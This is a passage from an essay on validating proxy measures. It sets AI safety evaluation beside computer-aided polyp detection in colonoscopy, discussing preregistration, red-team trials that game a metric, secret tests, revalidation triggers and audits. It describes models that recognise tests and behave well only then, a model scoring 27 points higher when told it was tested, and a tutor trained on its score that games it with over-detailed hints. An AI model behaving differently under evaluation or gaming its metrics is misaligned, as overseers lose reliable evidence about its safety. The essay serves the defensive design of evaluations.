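Using several measures helps less than it might seem to if a model can recognise all of them. Suppose that a safe model always passes three unrelated tests, while an unsafe one passes each of them half the time. The unsafe model would pass all three only 12.5% of the time, so three passes multiply the odds that a model is safe by 8. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the unsafe model recognises the tests and behaves well throughout. Its chance of passing all three becomes

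0.3 + 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.39

and the odds rise by a factor of only 2.6. However many tests of this kind the developer adds, the factor can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3. Kaur makes the general point that a single strategy adopted by the model limits the information that any combination of tests can provide. At least one measure should therefore come from somewhere else, such as records of harm.

The person choosing the measures also has to know what each one misses. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found this documented for only 34% of them.

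Preregistration means publishing the test plan before seeing the results. The developer would list the tests, the number of model versions and attempts, and the score that would trigger a restriction. This would answer Mowshowitz's complaint and let readers allow for luck if the developer picked the best of 27 variants. The developer could depart from the plan if it learned something unexpected during testing, as long as it reported the change and the reason.

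### Paying a team to game the measure

Before adopting a measure, a regulator can pay people to improve the score without improving anything else, much as Rex and Ponugoti did on a small scale by relabelling colonoscopies. Suppose a regulator plans to judge AI tutors by the share of homework questions they answer with a full solution, where lower is better. A program checks each reply for a full solution. The regulator considers a difference of 10 percentage points between tutors important.

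It should decide in advance how much inflation would disqualify the measure:

inflation = improvement in the score − real improvement

A reasonable limit on inflation is 5 points, half the difference that the regulator considers important. With more inflation than that, a developer could fake most of an important improvement. The regulator therefore rejects the measure unless the trial rules out inflation above 5 points.

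The regulator gives an outside team an AI tutor, the scoring rules, four weeks and $50,000, plus a bonus for each point by which it inflates the tutor's score. The team finds that it can split each solution across three replies so that none contains all of it. To measure the real change, teachers read 2,000 complete conversations from before the team's changes and 2,000 from after, without knowing which are which.

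After this trial, the regulator changes the program to score whole conversations and pays a new team to try again.

| What the program scores | Full solutions according to the program | Full solutions according to the teachers | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies | Fell from 40% to 18% | Fell from 42% to 41% | 22 − 1 = 21 points |
| Whole conversations | Fell from 41% to 36% | Fell from 42% to 38% | 5 − 4 = 1 point |

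The teachers' comparison has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. If the program scores enough conversations to make its own margin negligible, inflation in the second trial is probably no more than 4 points. The regulator rejects the original measure and can adopt the revised one. With 500 conversations in each group, the margin would have been 6 points, too wide to rule out inflation above the limit. Reading 4,000 conversations at three minutes each would take the teachers 200 hours per trial.

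The team should also try telling the model that it is in a test. In peralice's experiment, that alone improved Fable 5.2's score by 27 points, so the task would fail the 5-point rule as a measure of that model. Fable 5.1's score improved by only 4 points, but a regulator would need enough runs to rule out a larger improvement.

If a measure survives testing, one team with one budget has failed to game it. A large developer can spend far more, and training may produce a trick that no person thought of. The regulator should therefore keep some of the money to pay anyone who finds a new trick after the measure is adopted.

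### The objection to secret tests

Keeping tests secret reduces public scrutiny. Kaur could compare AdvBench with real chatbot queries, and Yu and colleagues could examine 210 benchmarks, because those tests were public. A secret test might contain wrong answers, ignore some groups of users or favour one developer's style, and outsiders couldn't find out. A company that failed it unfairly would also struggle to appeal.

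An evaluator can answer part of this objection by publishing everything except the questions currently in use. That includes the test's purpose, scoring rules and known error rates, as well as the questions from earlier rounds. Before each round, it can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file of questions, so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody changed them. An organisation independent of both the evaluator and the developers could inspect the current questions in confidence.

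If the old questions are published, developers may still train future models on them, and those models may become better at recognising the next test. I think the evaluator should accept that risk when a test can block a release, because the company and the public need to be able to check the decision. The case for publishing them is weaker when a developer uses the test only to find faults in its own models, because nobody outside the company has to rely on the result.

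## Revalidating the measure when the technology changes

Nearly all the evidence linking the adenoma detection rate (ADR) to cancer comes from doctors who searched the bowel unaided. Computer-aided detection (CADe), AI software that marks possible growths on the screen, raises the rate in a way that the registry studies did not cover. Until researchers revalidate the measure, a clinic cannot know whether a one-point rise in ADR with the software corresponds to as large a reduction in cancer as a one-point rise without it. AI developers face the same problem more often, because they replace their models every few months.

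### How much CADe raises the ADR

Sultan (2025), in *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy*, reports that the ADR rose by 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 6 to 10 points. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, gives the underlying rates from 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. At those rates, a relative increase of 8% would have been a gain of only 3 points.

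| Result | Without CADe | With CADe |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Share of adenomas missed | 35% | 16% |
| Patients with a harmless polyp found | 28.8% | 34.0% |

CADe therefore adds about 22 adenomas per 100 colonoscopies, of which only about one is advanced. Without CADe, nearly one in five of the adenomas that doctors find is advanced (12 of 65). These figures are rounded and come from different sets of trials, but the difference is too large for rounding to explain.

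The fall in missed adenomas is the strongest result in CADe's favour, since Rex ranks the miss rate well above the ADR. But the miss rate counts adenomas of every size, so it doesn't show whether doctors missed fewer of the dangerous ones.

Two trials published in 2026 found smaller gains. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested CADe on 1,356 patients at four Taiwanese centres that already had high ADRs. The ADR was 58.5% with the software and 53.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. About three-quarters of the extra adenomas measured 5 millimetres or less, and detection of advanced adenomas and serrated lesions did not change significantly. Doctors who had performed fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies had an ADR of 58.0% with CADe and 47.9% without it, compared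 with 58.7% and 55.4% for more experienced doctors.

The other trial, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, involved 914 patients and ten doctors, each with more than ten years' experience. Their ADR was 34.5% with CADe and 32.9% without. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from a loss of 4.5 percentage points to a gain of 7.7.

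The gain also depends on the product. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combines 48 trials and estimates a relative increase in ADR of 26% with ENDO-AID and 15% with GI Genius. From a starting rate of 37%, the ADR would rise by about 10 and 6 percentage points, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. It also suggests that both products help doctors find serrated lesions, but Saridakis and colleagues cite another analysis of 48 trials in which no product significantly improved the detection of serrated lesions or advanced adenomas.

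### Why 8 points may not mean 22% fewer cancers

In the Kaiser data, each extra point of ADR went with 3% fewer interval cancers. Over 8 points, that gives

0.97^8 = 0.78

or 22% fewer interval cancers. A hospital could easily use this figure to justify buying the software. But the 3% comes from comparing doctors, and other good habits of those with high ADRs may explain part of it.

CADe doesn't change any of these habits. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), guidance from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), includes this objection from clinical experts. They thought the earlier fall in cancers had probably come from better technique, which shows the doctor more of the bowel. The software can only mark a growth that is already on the screen.

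The extra adenomas are also less dangerous on average. One of NICE's experts estimated that less than 0.1% of polyps under 5 millimetres become cancer. In 10,000 colonoscopies, CADe would find about 2,200 extra adenomas, roughly 2,100 of them not advanced. If each of those 2,100 had a 0.1% risk of becoming cancer, removing them would prevent about two cancers. Any larger benefit would have to come mainly from the 100 or so extra advanced adenomas. That number is very uncertain, and NICE's reviewers found no statistically significant rise in advanced adenomas for any single product.

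There are still reasons to expect some benefit. In the British sigmoidoscopy trial, the doctors whose patients stayed protected longest had found more adenomas mainly by finding small ones. The estimate of 3% per point was also the same in Kaiser's data for 1998–2010 and 2011–2017, despite some improvement in equipment. But CADe differs from a sharper camera because it changes what doctors notice rather than what they can see. A fall in cancers seems plausible, but the trials cannot show whether it would be close to 22% or close to zero.

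### A model with the same assumption

The trials had not counted cancers, so Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025) simulated them in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*. In their model of 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69 who had a screening colonoscopy, 824 developed bowel cancer within ten years without CADe and 713 with it, or 11 fewer per 10,000. The guideline panels weighed this against 635 more people per 10,000 who would need more intensive follow-up, or about 58 for each cancer prevented.

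The estimates of 11 in 10,000 and 22% nearly agree. Kaiser's screening patients had 5.0 interval cancers per 10,000 person-years, which is about 50 per 10,000 people over ten years, and 22% of 50 is 11.

This agreement doesn't confirm either figure. ESGE explains that the modellers took the link between ADR and cancer from an observational study of doctors. If the link doesn't hold for adenomas found with CADe, both estimates are wrong. The model's estimate is also the larger of the two in relative terms, with interval cancers falling by 32%, from 34 to 23 per 10,000.

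The modelled result is also compatible with a range from 43 fewer cancers per 10,000 to 21 more. Hassan and colleagues found that it was sensitive to the assumed effects of screening on cancer and of CADe on the ADR. For people who have a colonoscopy after a positive stool test, they estimated only 5 fewer cancers per 10,000, but also just 82 more people in follow-up, because more than half of this group need it anyway.

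A longer time horizon might favour CADe, because small adenomas can take more than ten years to become cancers. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier US model by Thiruvengadam and colleagues, who estimated 79 fewer cancers per 10,000 people over a lifetime. They modelled a different screening programme, so the time horizon may not explain the whole difference. They also assumed that a higher ADR prevents cancer regardless of how the doctor achieves it.

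None of the 44 trials that ESGE considered had investigated cancer incidence or deaths. Saridakis and colleagues, whose search ran to August 2026, report that no randomised trial has shown a reduction in either. A draft of NICE's *Evidence generation plan* (2025) lists "no evidence" on changes in later cancer rates for all five products it covers. NICE knew of one study under way, on cancer rates after colonoscopy with ENDO-AID.

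### Four decisions from largely the same evidence

The BMJ, a medical journal, convened an international panel to write a guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025). The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) and ESGE issued their own guidance in the same period, and all three relied on the same simulation. Shahnaz Sultan led the AGA panel and co-wrote both the BMJ guideline and the simulation study. NICE decided a year later, after reviewing the trials and costs itself.

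| Body | Decision on CADe | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| BMJ panel | Weak recommendation against routine use | The burdens are likely and the benefits uncertain |
| AGA | No recommendation for or against | Very low certainty about cancer, set against follow-up and cost |
| ESGE | Weak recommendation in favour, for screening and follow-up | A chance of avoiding cancer outweighs the burdens |
| NICE | Six products allowed for four years while companies collect evidence | Probably more adenomas found, but uncertain effect on cancer and value for money |

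ESGE's vote shows that little of the split came from disagreement about the facts. Its members chose between two prepared statements. Both described the benefits as uncertain and listed the same burdens: more follow-up, more anxiety and the removal of growths that would never have caused harm. Members had to decide whether to give more weight to avoiding those burdens or to possibly avoiding cancer and death. Thirteen voted for CADe and six against. Members with financial ties to CADe products could not vote.

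Each statement also included a claim about what "most well-informed patients" would want. According to ESGE, neither its panel nor the BMJ's had relevant studies of patients' preferences about CADe, so both had to guess. Researchers could settle part of this disagreement without waiting for cancer outcomes by asking patients whether they would accept a 6.4-point higher chance of intensive follow-up for a 0.11-point lower chance of cancer, after explaining how uncertain the second number is.

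The bodies also required different evidence before acting. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* calls the ADR "an important surrogate outcome", but AGA would not recommend the software on that basis alone. The BMJ panel considered individual patients and left costs to a later version. AGA counted costs and resources, and NICE had to consider value for money. NICE's reviewers put the chance that each product was cost-effective at about 50%. Larry Kim, a gastroenterologist who was not on the AGA panel, told GI & Hepatology News that "when evidence for benefit is uncertain, underlying values are critical", according to an article on The Hospitalist's website.

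NICE's approach produces the missing data. The companies must collect evidence on adenomas by type and size, later cancers and changes in patients' care, and NICE may withdraw its guidance if they don't. But four years is a short time in which to measure an effect on cancers. Detecting a 22% reduction would take more than 500 interval cancers, or just over a million person-years at the rate among Kaiser's screening patients. If patients joined steadily over the four years, their average follow-up would be two years, so the study would need more than 500,000 patients. Even then, finding no difference would be weak evidence about small adenomas, because they would rarely have become cancers so soon.

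### Scoring doctors who use the software

A clinic that installs CADe also has to decide how to interpret its doctors' scores. With the average gain in the trials, a doctor whose unaided ADR is 29% would reach 35%, the current US minimum, without inspecting the bowel any better. The clinic would then no longer offer her the retraining that her unaided score would have prompted.

If the clinic reports assisted and unaided rates separately, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend, it can keep the 35% minimum for unaided examinations, where registry evidence supports the link with cancer. It has no comparable evidence for any minimum for assisted examinations, so it should report that rate without setting a minimum until it has such evidence.

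### What should trigger a new check in AI

Suppose researchers have tested ten changes to an AI tutor and shown that pupils' exam marks rise when the tutor gives fewer full solutions. The developer made all ten changes by rewriting the tutor's instructions. The developer now trains a new version directly to lower the share of full solutions, and the share falls as before. But the new version has learned to give hints so detailed that pupils only have to copy out the last line. Researchers can't use the ten earlier results to predict how this version will affect exam marks.

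A developer should therefore write down in advance which events will make it check a measure again.

| Trigger | Why the old evidence may not apply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New training method | It may raise the score by a route nobody has tested | Training a tutor directly on its score |
| New user group | The harm may develop differently | Giving a tutor tested on teenagers to eight-year-olds |
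| New use | The test may not cover the new situations | Using a homework tutor to teach whole lessons |
| Jump in the score without a known cause | The model may recognise the test or exploit a flaw in it | A failure rate that drops from 39% to 3% between versions |
| Score and a closer measure move apart | The score may no longer track the harm | A higher ADR with no more advanced adenomas |

NICE applied the rule about user groups to CADe. Most trials had excluded people with inflammatory bowel disease or Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of bowel cancer. NICE limited the software's use in both groups to research, because their bowels may look different or contain different types of growth.

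A jump needs a numerical definition, or people will explain it away. One option is to flag any gain larger than those in the data used to validate the measure. In Schultzberg's example of a customer-service agent, observed score gains average 0.5 points with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A gain of 8 points would be more than three standard deviations above average, and a company with 200 past changes would probably never have seen one. Yet his formula would put the chance that such a change has no benefit at only about 0.03%. The formula gives the lowest chance of no benefit to the largest gains, where the company has the least evidence, so a gain this large should be tested in a live experiment before release.

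### Why the warning data stop arriving

A company that releases changes based on test scores alone also loses the data that could show it was wrong to rely on them. Before it adopts this rule, it has a score and a real outcome for every past change. Afterwards, it runs live experiments only on changes with middling scores. Schultzberg points out that large score gains could stop helping customers while the results of the remaining experiments stayed the same.

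His remedy is to also run live experiments on a random fraction of the changes that the company would release under the rule. If necessary, the company can do the same for changes it would drop. The choice has to be random because staff might otherwise audit only the changes they already doubted, or only those they expected to succeed.

A fairly small number of audits can be enough. With Schultzberg's figures, changes released under the rule should raise the share of problems solved by an average of 0.38 points. If the score had lost all connection with the outcome, that average would fall to 0.05 points, the average for all changes. A single live experiment has a standard error of 0.3 points, which is too large to judge one change reliably, but ten randomly chosen audits together would have about an 80% chance of detecting the loss. If the connection had weakened by half, the company would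 need about 40 audits for the same chance of detecting it.

Audits make some customers wait for an improvement that probably works. Hospitals face a similar choice with CADe. Once a hospital switches the software on for every patient, it has nothing to compare its results with. It could instead leave the software off in a randomly chosen 5% of examinations, which would also let it monitor its doctors' unaided skill.

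A seven-day experiment cannot detect a late harm, so the developer of an AI tutor would need a longer audit. The developer could randomly choose some schools to keep the current version until the next public exam, while other schools receive every update. With a new version every six months, the comparison after two years would cover four updates. It would show whether pupils had done better or worse under the updates that the developer's tests had approved, but not which update caused a fall in marks. The developer would have to keep the old version running and fix any security flaws in it. It should also be ready to end the comparison early if one group clearly falls behind.

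### Outcomes to measure while waiting

When a harm takes too long to appear, researchers can measure something that lies between the early score and the harm. For CADe, the *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* recommends reporting adenomas per colonoscopy alongside the ADR, and cites evidence that patients whose doctors find more adenomas have fewer cancers later. Only a third of the panel supported this recommendation without reservation.

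Their caution seems right, because in the trials CADe raised the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy by about a third and the ADR by about a fifth, but hardly changed the number of advanced adenomas. An intermediate outcome is useful here only if the new technology can't improve it just by finding more small adenomas. Advanced adenomas found at a later colonoscopy would be a better choice. Researchers could invite everyone in a trial back after three years, whatever the first examination found, and count the advanced adenomas in each group. Both groups would need the same interval, because CADe otherwise brings more people back early.

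The same reasoning suggests intermediate outcomes for AI.

| Late harm | What to measure sooner | When | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils learn less | Marks on an unaided test with unfamiliar problems | One month and one term | Losses that build up over years |
| People manage badly without a chatbot | Tasks completed during a randomly timed week without it | Every six months | Decisions too rare to arise in a week |
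| Hidden flaws in AI-written software | Serious flaws that experts find in a random sample of released code | Three months after release | Flaws that depend on future attacks or unusual inputs |
| Gradual shifts in belief | Differences in opinion between randomly assigned groups | Three months and one year | Shifts too small for the sample to detect |

These are still proxies, and each needs its own check against the harm. But a developer can obtain them before it replaces the model, and they would catch some failures that the early score misses. For example, the tutor that gives overly detailed hints would pass a check that counts full solutions, but its pupils would probably do badly on unfamiliar problems a month later.

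### Giving safety evidence an expiry date

Triggers for revalidation work only if someone notices the event. A developer may not realise that its users have become younger, or that a routine update has changed how a model responds to tests. Evidence for a safety measure should therefore also expire on a fixed date.

The colonoscopy guidelines use both methods. NICE's permission lasts four years and then needs a new decision. AGA planned to revisit its guideline within one to two years. The BMJ panel set no date, but committed to updating its advice if new trials substantially changed its conclusions about cancer, deaths or burdens.

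Evidence about AI systems should expire much sooner. If a developer replaces its model every six months, a one-year limit would span two generations. Each safety claim should include the model version, the training method, the users and the date of the last check, so that an outsider can tell whether the claim still applies.

When the evidence behind a score expires, the developer need not withdraw its model. It could still use the score for monitoring and disclosure, but it could no longer rely on the score to release a change without a live experiment or a staged release. To renew the evidence, the developer would submit the latest audits, intermediate outcomes and any late harms recorded since the last check.

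The late outcomes will nearly always concern models no longer in use, but they are still worth collecting because they show whether a measure kept predicting harm as training methods changed. A measure that has kept predicting harm through several such changes deserves more trust after the next one than a measure that researchers have checked only once.
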